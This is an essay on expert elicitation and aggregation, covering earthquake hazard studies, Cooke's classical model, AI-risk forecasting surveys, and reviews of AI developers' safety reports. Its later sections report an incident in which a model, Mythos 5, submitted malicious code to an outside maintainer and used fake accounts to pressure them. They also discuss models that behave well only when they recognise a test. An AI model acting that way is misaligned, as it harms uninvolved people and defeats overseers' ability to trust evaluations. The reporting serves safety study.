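Experts often give ranges that are too narrow. One warning sign is a range that covers only the results of published models, as if the literature had already explored every possibility. A facilitator can ask what would have to be true for the answer to lie outside the range, and whether the expert can rule that out. The facilitator can also measure how often experts' ranges miss the truth by asking them questions with known answers. But asking everyone to widen their ranges is risky, as Livermore's averages showed.

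Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to a number one has already seen. It may show up as estimates that barely move when important new data arrive. The NRC advises teams not to write up their draft models in detail, because people who have spent weeks defending a number on paper are reluctant to change it. (The IPCC's suggestion that authors record their own views before a discussion guards against a related problem, anchoring on a colleague.)

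If a company has already chosen a reactor designed for a certain strength of shaking, the evaluators may anchor on that strength and drift towards a hazard the reactor can withstand. To prevent this, analysts can hide the actual values in early results by dividing them all by a reference value. The evaluators can then see that one model gives twice the shaking of another without knowing whether either would rule out the reactor.

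An ill-defined question produces disagreement that disappears when somebody clarifies it. Two experts may give different probabilities that a wall will fail because one assumed a wet floor and the other a dry one. At the SSHAC workshops, discussions of exactly where experts differed uncovered several such misunderstandings. One participant said at the end, "It is astonishing how much everyone now agrees."

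A question can also be clear but badly divided. Seismologists often describe how frequently earthquakes occur with the formula

log₁₀ *N* = *a* − *bM*,

where *N* is the number of earthquakes per year of at least magnitude *M*. Suppose an expert considers two descriptions of a region plausible: *a* = 4 with *b* = 1, or *a* = 3 with *b* = 0.8. Both predict an earthquake of magnitude 5 or more about once every ten years. But an interviewer who asks about *a* and *b* separately may record two values for each and combine them freely. The pair *a* = 4 and *b* = 0.8 predicts one such earthquake every year, and *a* = 3 with *b* = 1 predicts one per century. The expert now appears to be unsure by a factor of 100 about something on which both descriptions agree. Budnitz and colleagues found that this kind of error had caused trouble in past studies, and recommended showing experts the consequences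 of their answers before making them final.

Some evaluators keep acting as proponents, putting all their weight on one model, often their own, without giving a technical reason for rejecting the others. The team's leader should raise the problem with them and, if nothing changes, remove them. Budnitz and colleagues advise agreeing on the grounds for removal with the panel in advance, which is sensible because a leader could otherwise remove an awkward member who has a good argument. The test should be whether the person can explain the rival models fairly and say what is wrong with them. Someone who does that and still puts 95% on one model has evaluated the evidence and should stay.

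### Cost and duration

Budnitz and colleagues wrote in 1997 that some applications were important enough for sponsors to spend a million dollars or more (roughly two million today) on the analysis and the science behind it. According to the NRC, cost, time and complexity increase most between Levels 2 and 3. At Level 3, organisers must arrange contracts, travel and meetings for many more people, and the project manager spends at least half of each working week on the study. Level 4 costs somewhat more because the facilitator has to meet each expert or team separately. The NRC considers Levels 3 and 4 equally reliable, so most sponsors of nuclear studies now choose Level 3.

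PreventionWeb's *New seismic model will refine hazard analysis at US nuclear plants* reported that a Level 3 study of earthquake sources in the central and eastern United States took four years. An AI developer may release many models in that time. The study did not cover ground motion, which needed a separate project. But it replaced seismic models from the late 1980s, and any plant in the region could use it after adding details of its own site. Four years is easier to justify for a question that dozens of plants share than for one about a single plant.

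Sponsors with less time can instead strengthen a Level 2 study by adding a workshop where proponents debate their models, enlarging the team of evaluators, or inviting a peer reviewer to watch the working meetings. Each addition costs money, but the sponsor can spend it on the part of the question that experts dispute.

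## Combining experts' probabilities and testing their accuracy

After questioning the experts, an organiser has to turn their separate answers into advice. Suppose a regulator will license a machine only if its probability of serious failure is under 0.001 per year. Of the nine experts it consults, six say 0.0005 and three say 0.02.

### How the rule can decide the outcome

| Rule | Combined probability | Under 0.001? |
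|---|---|---|
| Median (the middle answer) | 0.0005 | Yes |
| Geometric mean (the ninth root of the nine answers multiplied together) | about 0.0017 | No |
| Average | 0.007 | No |

With the same expert answers, the machine gets its licence under the median but not under the other two rules. An organiser who chooses the rule after seeing the answers can therefore determine the result.

The median protects the regulator from extreme answers, such as those of the outlying ground-motion expert in the Livermore earthquake study. But it would still be 0.0005 if the three worried experts had said 0.5 instead of 0.02, so a third of the panel can be very worried without affecting the result.

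The average suits a decision based on expected costs. If each expert is equally likely to be right, there is a two-thirds chance that the true figure is 0.0005 and a one-third chance that it is 0.02, so the probability of a failure next year is 0.007. But the three high answers make up 95% of the total, so a few careless experts could block a safe machine.

The geometric mean works best when experts err by multiples, because an answer ten times too high then cancels one ten times too low. Its supporters also like that, in principle, the result is the same whether the experts update their answers on new evidence before the organiser combines them or the organiser updates the combined figure. This holds only if the organiser rescales the combined probabilities to add up to 1. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, give the example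 of two experts who say 0.01 and 0.99. The geometric mean of their probabilities that the event will happen is about 0.1, and so is the geometric mean of their probabilities that it won't. Rescaling makes both 0.5. Rescaling hardly matters for small probabilities like the nine experts' answers, but even with it, a single expert who says zero reduces the whole result to zero.

The average seems the best default for a licensing decision, provided that somebody first checks the reasons behind the highest answers. The regulator should choose the rule in advance and still publish all nine answers, because an average of 0.007 could also come from nine experts who all said 0.007. If those nine were right, the chance of at least one failure in 50 years would be about 30%. With the six-to-three split it is about 23%, because the machine is probably very safe but may be very dangerous. The split also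 gives the regulator a reason to find out what the three experts know or assume that the six do not.

Organisers can also go wrong by averaging the end points of experts' ranges. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) gives a hypothetical example in which one expert's 90% range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11. Averaging the end points gives 5 to 6, a narrow range that both experts consider very unlikely. Averaging the probability distributions keeps both possibilities. In a real case, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella. The correct number was 200. The average of their median estimates was 533, but the median of their combined distributions was close to 200.

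### Weighting experts by their answers

All these rules treat the experts as equals. In the 1980s, the mathematician Roger Cooke developed an alternative called the classical model, which gives more weight to experts who do well on seed questions. The organisers know the answers, or will soon learn them, but the experts do not. For each question, experts give three values that they think the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below.

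The three values create four intervals. If the expert judges uncertainty well, about 5% of the true answers should fall in the lowest interval, 45% in each of the middle two and 5% in the highest. The calibration score measures how well the expert's results match this pattern. Let *N* be the number of seed questions, *p*ᵢ the expected share of true answers in interval *i*, and *s*ᵢ the actual share. Cooke (2016), in *Cross Validation of Classical Model for Structured Expert Judgment*, defines the mismatch as

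*R* = 2*N* × Σ *s*ᵢ ln(*s*ᵢ/*p*ᵢ),

adding up the four intervals and counting an empty one as zero. The calibration score is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would have a mismatch of *R* or more by chance. Analysts read it from a standard statistical curve, the chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. The curve is only an approximation when there are few questions.

Suppose Alice and Ben each answer ten seed questions.

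| | Below the 5% value | 5% to 50% | 50% to 95% | Above the 95% value | *R* | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | | |
| Alice | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.89 | about 0.83 |
| Ben | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 15.0 | about 0.002 |

For Alice, the calculation is

*R* = 20 × (0.1 ln 2 + 0.4 ln 0.889 + 0.4 ln 0.889 + 0.1 ln 2) ≈ 0.89.

For Ben it is

*R* = 20 × (0.3 ln 6 + 0.2 ln 0.444 + 0.2 ln 0.444 + 0.3 ln 6) ≈ 15.0.

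Ben's ranges should have contained the true answer nine times in ten, but they missed six. Alice's score means that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly as she did 83% of the time, not that she has an 83% chance of being right.

With only ten questions, a single answer can change the score a lot. If one of the answers in Alice's second interval had fallen below her 5% value instead, her score would have dropped from 0.83 to about 0.31.

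An expert could be well calibrated but useless if they gave very wide ranges, so the model also includes an information score, which rises as the ranges get narrower. An expert's weight is proportional to the calibration score multiplied by the information score. If Alice and Ben were equally informative, Alice would get more than 400 times Ben's weight. Even if Ben were three times as informative, she would get about 150 times his weight.

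Experts whose calibration falls below a cut-off get no weight. Analysts set the cut-off at the level that gives the combined distribution the best score on the seed questions. Under this rule, experts maximise their expected score in the long run only by stating what they really believe. But the rule may give weight to only one or two experts on a panel of twenty.

Cooke and colleagues compiled 49 studies with 530 experts and found that about three-quarters of the experts would fail a conventional calibration test by scoring below 0.05. This matters even to an organiser who prefers to weight experts equally, because a regulator who takes experts' 90% ranges literally will often be misled.

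### Testing the weights on new questions

Researchers test the weighted combination on seed questions, whose answers they already know, because in most studies nobody will learn the answers to the real questions for decades, if ever. They set some seed questions aside, calculate weights from the others, and check how well the combination predicts the answers to the ones they set aside. Testing it on the same questions that set the weights would prove little.

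Early results conflicted. As Colson and Cooke recount, the first such test removed one question at a time and found that performance weights beat equal weights in nine of 14 studies, which could easily be luck. Other researchers found a significant advantage across 28 studies, but no significant advantage when they extended the analysis to 40.

Cooke objected that testing his method by removing one question at a time is biased against it. Suppose one expert says a coin has an 80% chance of landing heads and another says 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, the two deserve equal weight, and the combined prediction is 50%. But if the tester removes one tail, the remaining tosses favour the first expert by four to one, and the combined prediction gives the removed tail only a 32% chance. Removing a head has the same effect in reverse, so the method looks worse than it is. This objection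 is convincing, though it doesn't show that the method would win a fair test.

Colson and Cooke tried to test performance weights on questions that had not been used to set them. They set aside 20% of each study's seed questions in every possible way, so a study with ten questions had 45 possible pairs for testing. Performance weights did better than equal weights in 26 of 33 studies. In the later collection by Cooke and colleagues, they did better in 42 of 49, which would happen less than once in five million times if the two methods were equally good.

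Performance weights won these comparisons on a score that multiplies calibration by information. They won because their ranges were narrower. On calibration alone, equal weights averaged 0.54 and performance weights 0.43. Cooke and colleagues call this loss of calibration modest, and a perfectly calibrated expert would average only 0.5. But two test questions can barely detect ranges that are too narrow. If an expert's "90%" ranges contain the truth 80% of the time, both answers will still fall inside them in 64% of tests, compared with 81% for an expert whose ranges are accurate. A regulator concerned about a rare disaster may prefer a wider range.

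Using the same data, Cooke and colleagues compared each method's best single estimates with the true values. The typical error from averaging the experts' medians was 1.46 times the error from combining their full distributions with equal weights, and 1.65 times the error from combining them with performance weights. Most of the improvement therefore came from asking for ranges and combining the full distributions, which is easier to do because it needs no seed questions. This matters because simple averages of best guesses can be unstable. Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, finds that the errors include so many extreme values that their average may not settle as more are added.

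Luck might also explain some of the differences in experts' scores. To test this, Cooke and colleagues shuffled each panel's answers among imaginary experts, question by question, 1,000 times per study. The real panel's average calibration beat 95% of the shuffled panels in 20 of the 49 studies. If skill did not persist from one question to the next, this should have happened in only two or three. By their estimate, luck could still explain the differences in about a fifth of the studies.

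So some experts are consistently better at answering seed questions, but critics doubt that this makes them better at the questions a regulator cares about, because nobody has a reliable measure of expertise in the subject itself. Bolger and Rowe hold in *There is Data, and then there is Data* (2015) that only experiments can determine whether unequal weights are useful. Cooke complained in *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment* (2015) that their evaluation didn't use the extensive public performance data. His data are strong evidence against the claim that experts differ only by luck, but they can't fully answer the critics, because the test questions are seed questions too. Cooke also invented the method and co-wrote the tests on 33 and 49 studies, but anyone can download and check the data. Colson and Cooke report that a larger test on 62 studies, which Cooke did not co-write, also favoured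 performance weights.

### Twenty experts on the ice sheets

*Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment* (Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2019) applied the classical model to the dispute that had troubled the IPCC. According to Cooke, a co-author, the data cover 20 experts and 16 seed questions. The experts estimated how much the Greenland and Antarctic ice sheets would add to sea level under two levels of warming.

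| Warming by 2100 | Median rise from ice sheets by 2100 | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| 2°C | 26 cm | 81 cm |
| 5°C | 51 cm | 178 cm |

Other glaciers and the expansion of warming seawater add to these figures. With 5°C of warming, the 95th percentile for total sea level rise is above 2 metres, so the experts' combined judgment gives at least a one-in-twenty chance of a rise that large. By 2200, the 95th percentile for the ice sheets alone is 7.5 metres.

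The study also covered how the ice sheets' losses might be related. If the same warming speeds up ice loss in both Greenland and Antarctica, the worst outcomes are more likely to coincide than if the two were independent. Allowing for such links raised the estimates by roughly 15%.

This study, which the IPCC drew on in 2021, gives the engineer planning a sea wall the probability she lacked for a 2-metre rise in sea level. If she expects 5°C of warming, she can weigh the cost of extra height against a chance of about 5%. Willy Aspinall, a co-author, said in the University of Bristol's announcement that looking only at the "likely" range could lead to a poor evaluation of the true risks.

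The engineer should not rely too heavily on the exact figure of 5%. Cooke and colleagues tested the study with 13 of the 16 seed questions at a time, which gives 560 possible sets. Eight of the 20 experts received some weight in at least one set, and for seven of those eight the weight ranged from zero to one. A slightly different list of seed questions could therefore have given all the weight to a different expert. Cooke and colleagues acknowledge that such tests support the method in general and not any particular set of weights. Also publishing the equal-weight result and the individual answers would show the engineer how much her 5% depends on which experts received weight.

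### What forecasters expect from AI

Elicitations on AI have produced much wider disagreements. In the summer of 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, a US research group, ran a tournament on threats to humanity with specialists and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. The median specialist saw a 20% chance that, by 2100, some catastrophe would kill at least a tenth of humanity within a few years, compared with 9% for the median superforecaster. The median estimates for human extinction caused by AI were about 3% among specialists and 0.4% among superforecasters.

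The institute then tried to find out why such people disagree. In April and May 2023 it recruited 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. They debated the arguments and looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers could change their minds. The concerned group's median probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. An existential catastrophe here includes a collapse of civilisation as well as extinction. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues later published the study in a journal as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025).

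Neither group moved much towards the other. One of the best questions they found was whether evaluators would conclude by 2030 that an AI model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The researchers expected the answer to close only about one percentage point of the 20-point gap. The groups were much closer on the broader question of whether AI would cause extinction, a large fall in population or widespread misery within the next thousand years. The sceptics gave this a 30% chance and the concerned group 40%. Part of the dispute was therefore about how soon and how badly things might go wrong. According to a summary of Vox's *Why can’t anyone agree on how dangerous AI will be?* (2024), the groups also disagreed about who bears the burden of proof, a dispute about how much proof to require rather than about the evidence.

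Combining the groups' medians would hide all this. The medians have an average of about 10% and a geometric mean of about 1.5%, and it may be that no participant believed either figure.

Surveys can show how views change over time if the questions are clear. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked when a commercial AI system would outperform 90th-percentile professionals at nearly all the non-physical work in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happened, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters gave the same 80% and a median date of 2047. Someone who gave exactly the experts' median answers would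 see only a 40% chance by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5), so the headline "Experts expect it in 2050" would be misleading.

The question is about what the panel will agree on, so it needs no official judge, but it can confuse people. Forecasting that a quarter of one's colleagues will choose a scenario is different from giving that scenario a 25% chance of happening. The institute revised an earlier report from the same panel after critics objected to how it had presented a question of this kind.

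Forecasts about the near future have already shown a consistent error. Another question in the 2026 survey used a benchmark from METR, an organisation that tests AI models' abilities. The benchmark measures the longest software tasks, in hours of skilled human work, that a model can complete 80% of the time. When the survey opened on 20 April, the record was 1.5 hours, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The median expert had predicted that models would reach eight hours in 2030, which already looked too late.

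Forecasters in the 2022 tournament had also underestimated AI progress. Specialists gave probabilities of only 21%, 25% and 44% to the progress that AI models made on three benchmarks by mid-2025, and superforecasters underestimated it even more. In a separate study of biological risks, most experts did not expect AI to reach a certain threshold until 2030, but it had done so by early 2025. These questions are related, so they aren't fully independent tests, but the results suggest that a good record in other subjects doesn't guarantee good forecasts about AI.

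### Turning test results into risk estimates

Some researchers ask experts about shorter-term harms instead. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025, showing them one another's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. On average, the experts gave 18 of 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if governments and companies continued their existing practices. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities.

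A catastrophe could mean over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or damage such as the global collapse of democracy, so two experts who gave the same probability may have had very different events in mind. The published interval for the 21.5% was 16.9–26.4%, but this reflects only how precisely the survey measured the average. A panel split between 1% and 42% could have an interval just as narrow if it were large enough. Saeri and colleagues say the averages summarise what experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies.

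SaferAI, a research organisation, has connected experts' judgments more closely with what developers measure. Its study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), used Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises. The researchers told experts that a criminal group had a 25% chance of creating working malware without AI, then asked them to estimate the chance if the group had a model that could solve exercises up to a given difficulty. The experts estimated 30–35% for the models of the time and 40–65% for a model that could solve the hardest exercises.

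Seven experts answered in two separate groups, but the researchers excluded two experts for misreading the question. In each round, experts wrote down an estimate, discussed it for five minutes and revised it. On the easiest exercise, discussion persuaded one expert to go from 75% to 30%. On the fourth exercise, the average after discussion rose from 52% to 58% in one group and fell from 33.5% to 33% in the other, so the gap between the groups grew from 18 points to 25.

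One group thought that a model able to solve such hard exercises would greatly help criminals with limited skills. The other thought that tidy exercises reveal little about the messy work of building and using malware. One group had three experts and the other had two, so the size of the gap between them means little, but the reason for it is useful. More exercises of the same kind would not settle the dispute, but an experiment in which people attempt realistic tasks with and without the model might.

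The pilot also shows that discussion can make a small group agree too soon. If the organisers had put everyone in one group, they might have seen agreement on one theory and never learned that another group could reach the opposite view. Discussion can also correct misunderstandings, as it did at the earthquake workshops. Recording estimates before and after discussion, as the pilot did, lets readers see both effects.

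A larger project, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), built nine risk models that break cyberattacks into the number of attackers, how often they try, their chance of success and the damage they cause. Nine cybersecurity experts gave estimates for one of these models. A computer drew thousands of values from each expert's ranges and pooled the results, so the final distribution still shows their disagreement. The experts differed more about numbers of attackers and amounts of damage than about probabilities. Their disagreement grew as the exercises got harder, so it was greatest for the most capable AI models, about which a regulator would most want advice.

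The researchers also used language models as simulated experts, which gave lower estimates of total risk than the human experts did, with narrower ranges. Simulated experts are cheap enough to use for all nine risk models, but their narrow ranges could just reflect overconfidence. The project found that AI already increased the risk in seven of the nine scenarios. The researchers advise against using the exact numbers for decisions yet, and the method is currently better for finding the step on which experts disagree.

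### Seed questions for events that have never happened

Seed questions only have to come from the same field as the real ones, so they can be written for AI risk even though AI has never destroyed civilisation. Nobody had seen the West Antarctic ice sheet collapse either. Cooke and colleagues suggest describing an experiment that would answer the real question if anyone could carry it out, then looking for similar measurements that exist but are unpublished. For the criminal group and its malware, the measurement might be the result of a trial in which volunteers attempt part of the work with an AI model's help. Scores on the next model to be tested would also work, as long as none of the experts has inside knowledge.

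Such questions can reveal experts whose ranges are too narrow, and the record on benchmarks suggests that many experts would have this problem. It is much less clear that the questions can identify who is right about a catastrophe. An expert may know how quickly test scores rise but have no special insight into how governments would respond to a large cyberattack.

Seed questions also cannot distinguish between people who make the same short-term predictions. If a concerned forecaster and a sceptic agree about the next three years but disagree about the following seventy, they will get the same score on questions that resolve in three years. The 2023 study included an extensive search for questions that would distinguish the groups, but even one of the best would close only about a twentieth of the gap between them. METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute instead asked eight AI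 experts and ten superforecasters what would follow from several hypothetical developments in AI. If one of those developments occurs, researchers can at least check what each person said would come next.

Some disputes about rare events can be tested with enough cases. In the example of the nine experts, about 150 years of operation without a failure would be 20 times as likely if the true yearly probability of failure were 0.0005 as if it were 0.02. A hundred similar machines would provide that experience in 18 months. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) notes that there is still little data on damage directly linked to AI systems. Cyberattacks are common, so records of them could eventually provide such data. Existential risk offers no such sample, because there is only one civilisation to observe.

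It therefore seems reasonable to use performance weights for frequent, measurable steps, such as whether a phishing message succeeds, and equal weights for the final step to a catastrophe. If a panel uses performance weights for that final step too, it should not give an expert zero weight because of a few bad answers about benchmarks. That expert may be the only one who has thought of how the catastrophe could happen.

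## How reviews of AI developers' safety work treat disagreement now

Published reviews of AI safety work mostly describe disagreement in words and seldom attach probabilities to it. Some reviews cover the whole field, while others examine one company's claims about its own models.

### Surveys of the field

The countries at the first AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in 2023, asked for a regular review of the science. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), 29 nations, the UN, the European Union and the OECD each nominated a representative to an advisory panel for the latest edition. Over 100 experts contributed, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and they had full discretion over the text. Governments therefore cannot reword a finding, as IPCC delegates can, or hold up the report by withholding consent. But because governments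 have not approved the text, a minister who dislikes the report can easily ignore it.

The January 2025 edition described a split over whether people might lose control of AI within several years. Some experts thought this implausible, some thought it likely, and others gave it a modest chance but considered it serious enough to deserve attention. This description is much more informative for officials than a vague sentence everyone could accept, though it would have been more useful with the number of experts who held each view. The contributors also wrote that they still disagreed on several questions. The reports do not appear to include signed dissents, so readers cannot tell who rejected which finding.

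The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI in 2025, with a mandate to document both consensus and disagreements. The United Nations says the panel's 40 members serve in a personal capacity. The executive summary of the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), published in July, does not describe any dispute among experts. It warns that the gap between what AI can do and how well people manage the risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", which someone who puts the chance at 1% and someone who puts it at 50% could both accept.

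A disclaimer describes the report as a "broad consensus" and adds that members are not expected to endorse every point. This keeps a single member from blocking publication, which is an advantage over the IPCC's way of choosing its dates. But it casts a little doubt on every finding instead of marking the ones that members disputed. An official reading a sentence about jobs or losing control cannot tell whether two members doubted it or fifteen did. The panel plans shorter briefs on particular themes, which would have room to explain such disputes.

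*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) had an easier task because it sought agreement only on which research matters most. The report followed a conference in Singapore in May and had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei. Researchers who expect a catastrophe and researchers who think the danger is remote can both want tests that a model cannot distinguish from ordinary use. Rival companies can agree too, because they lose little by sharing most safety research.

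The priorities range from filtering abusive images out of training data to overseeing AI systems that do safety work. A list can include all of these without ranking them for funding. The report does state that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents and that developers need stronger incentives to use them. This is a pointed finding given how many contributors came from developers, but it doesn't help an official decide whether a particular model is safe.

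The three surveys are not independent, because some of the same people worked on them. Bengio leads the first, co-chairs the UN panel and sits on the Singapore report's steering committee. Stephen Clare, another lead author of the first survey, and Leslie Teo, a member of the UN panel, both contributed to the Singapore report.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR has published several reviews of risk reports by Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined the company's argument that two of its models posed a "very low but not negligible" risk of sabotage. Sabotage here means a model acting on its own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR read the report with and without redactions and agreed with Anthropic's assessment.

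In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, again without redactions. This time it found weak reasoning in several places. It mainly disagreed with Anthropic about how reliably the company's alignment assessment would detect a model that does not act as its developers intend.

A clean result means little if the assessment would usually miss the problem. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is misaligned, and the assessment never raises a false alarm. If it would catch a misaligned model 90% of the time, a clean result should lower the reviewer's estimate to about 1%. If it would catch one only 30% of the time, the estimate should fall only to about 7%. Two reviewers who disagree about how often the assessment catches misaligned models can therefore draw different conclusions from the same clean result.

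METR's next review dealt with automated research. A model that could do research without people might speed up the development of weapons, or of AI itself. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the chance of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research in any field was very low. The model already scored near the top on most of the company's tests of autonomy, so these tests could no longer show that it could not automate research. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, who said whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools.

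METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but thought that Anthropic's evidence did not establish it. With only that evidence, METR would probably have disagreed. It relied instead on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field. METR's updated *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* gave each major claim up to three separate ratings.

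| Anthropic's claim | Reasoning | Information provided | Does METR agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 is not close to fully automating research in key fields | Significant issues | Sufficient | Yes |
| That is enough to consider the risk low for now | Significant issues | Not rated | Uncertain |
| The risk of a catastrophe by this route is very low | Significant issues | Sufficient | Yes |
| The same would hold if every developer had similar models and practices | Sufficient | Not rated | Yes |
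| If Anthropic becomes less confident, its risk reports must become more comprehensive | Sufficient | Not rated | Yes |

METR's ratings show that it accepted the third claim for its own reasons and was unsure of the second, on which Anthropic's argument depended, whereas a vote would have recorded only that METR was in favour. METR saw a danger even without full automation, because progress could still speed up enormously if AI systems did all the engineering and ran every experiment while people only chose the direction. It also wanted an actual argument that AI research would be automated before other dangerous kinds of research, because Anthropic was using the automation of AI research as an early warning for them.

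Most of the other objections concerned the survey. The lowest answer employees could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". All 16 could have put the chance at 40% and still chosen that answer, which would be alarming given the report's conclusion that the risk is very low. The survey also said that it would help rule a higher danger level in or out, and asked about abilities "that we don't expect to see". METR recommended neutral wording, more respondents and an option such as "below 1%".

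Five of the 16 initially chose a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five and later reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. It said they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw only summaries of these conversations and found no sign of strong pressure. Still, following up only the worrying answers could have biased the survey, because nobody asked the other 11 whether they had misread the question in the opposite direction.

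One of the five never answered the question directly, and METR objected that Anthropic had counted this person as a "no". METR expected the company to correct the report, so it published two reviews in May, one of the report as it stood and one that assumed the correction. The second dropped this objection and a minor one but kept the rest of METR's criticism of Anthropic's reasoning, including the objections about the 50% option and about research speeding up before full automation.

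METR's review meets most of the tests of a useful dissent. METR names the disputed steps, grades each objection by whether it could change the conclusion, and suggests better evidence. The review also depended heavily on access. Anthropic gave METR a private supplement that included the survey questions, an internal review of the report and some results from monitoring the pace of Anthropic's research. METR could also draw on material from its earlier review, including answers to more than two dozen questions. Readers outside the company can't check most of this material.

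METR began the review on 6 March, sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft on 14 April, and finished both versions on 27 April. A confidentiality agreement allowed Anthropic to redact sensitive information and gave it a general right to veto publication. Anthropic made no redactions and let METR say publicly throughout that a review was under way, so people would have noticed a veto. Still, a sponsor of the National Academies has no such power, and METR wants future agreements to allow redactions but not a veto.

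A separate METR project from earlier in 2026, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), went further by assessing risks across several developers under agreements that gave the developers no right to approve the industry-level publication. METR acknowledged that the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability.

### Two accounts of one incident

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was checking whether they could steal protected data from a simulated network. It had deliberately left internet access on and the usual safeguards off. After failing to solve one challenge by permitted means, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test. It then used fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer never did,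 and AISI found no real harm.

UK AISI's *Incident Report* disclosed the cybertesting incident in August, and on 23 October AISI and Anthropic each published an analysis. Both had a stake in the explanation, since AISI had set up the test and Anthropic had trained the model. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. The two groups discussed their findings as they worked. Their terms let a few researchers on each side study the full transcripts and a larger group see redacted ones.

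In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the attack in a simulation for AISI. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run even with 16 such edits, although when asked separately it usually said that the attack would harm a real person. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 runs.

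They then gave eight models 100 other simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs. Its successor, Mythos 5.1, did so in 0.3%, and the newer Opus 5.5 never did.

XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) compares Anthropic's and AISI's analyses. Both found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model and that newer ones behaved far better, but they explained the improvement differently. Anthropic suggested that better alignment training may have contributed. AISI could not rule out that the newer models behaved well because they had recognised the test. In only 2% of runs did Mythos 5 raise the possibility that it was in an alignment test, and Järviniemi and colleagues found much higher awareness in the newer Anthropic models.

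Both sides accept the drop and both explanations predict it, so the dispute is about method. As a rough calculation, suppose a model never attacks when it recognises a test and otherwise attacks in 60% of runs, as Mythos 5 did. For test awareness alone to bring its overall rate down to 0.3%, the model would have to recognise the test in 99.5% of runs.

Anthropic has published figures, based on evidence from inside its models, on how often awareness of being tested shaped a choice in its behavioural audits. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes them as 35% of transcripts for Mythos 5.1 and 43% for Mythos 5.2. AISI's scenarios may have been easier to recognise than those audits, so the 35% can't simply replace the 99.5%. Even so, the gap between them suggests that part of the improvement may be real. A direct test would need scenarios that the newer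 models do not recognise, and AISI is trying to make its simulations more realistic. cheema complains that Anthropic's latest report on its models hardly estimates how awareness changes their behaviour, which a reader would need to know to settle the matter.

Publishing two accounts kept the disagreement on record, whereas a joint report might have said only that the newer models "performed better". But readers have to compare two long documents to find it. As with the two earthquake studies, finding the cause of the disagreement will take further work. AISI is sharing the transcripts with METR for an independent review.

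### How often safety researchers agree

Reviewers could settle such disputes more easily if they shared a standard for good alignment work. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) partly measures whether they do. It tests whether AI models can judge safety research proposals, which first required finding out how well people agree about them.

Baig and colleagues derived 45 research questions from 93 proposals that staff at Anthropic, AISI and Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, had written for a fellowship programme. A Claude model then wrote three new proposals for each question. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored these 135 proposals from 1 to 5. Four researchers judged the three proposals for each question, first alone and then after discussing them in pairs. Baig and colleagues measured agreement by comparing each researcher's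 preference between two proposals with the preferences of the other pair, whom that researcher had not talked to.

| Which preferences they compared, for proposals answering the same question | Agreement with the other pair |
|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% |
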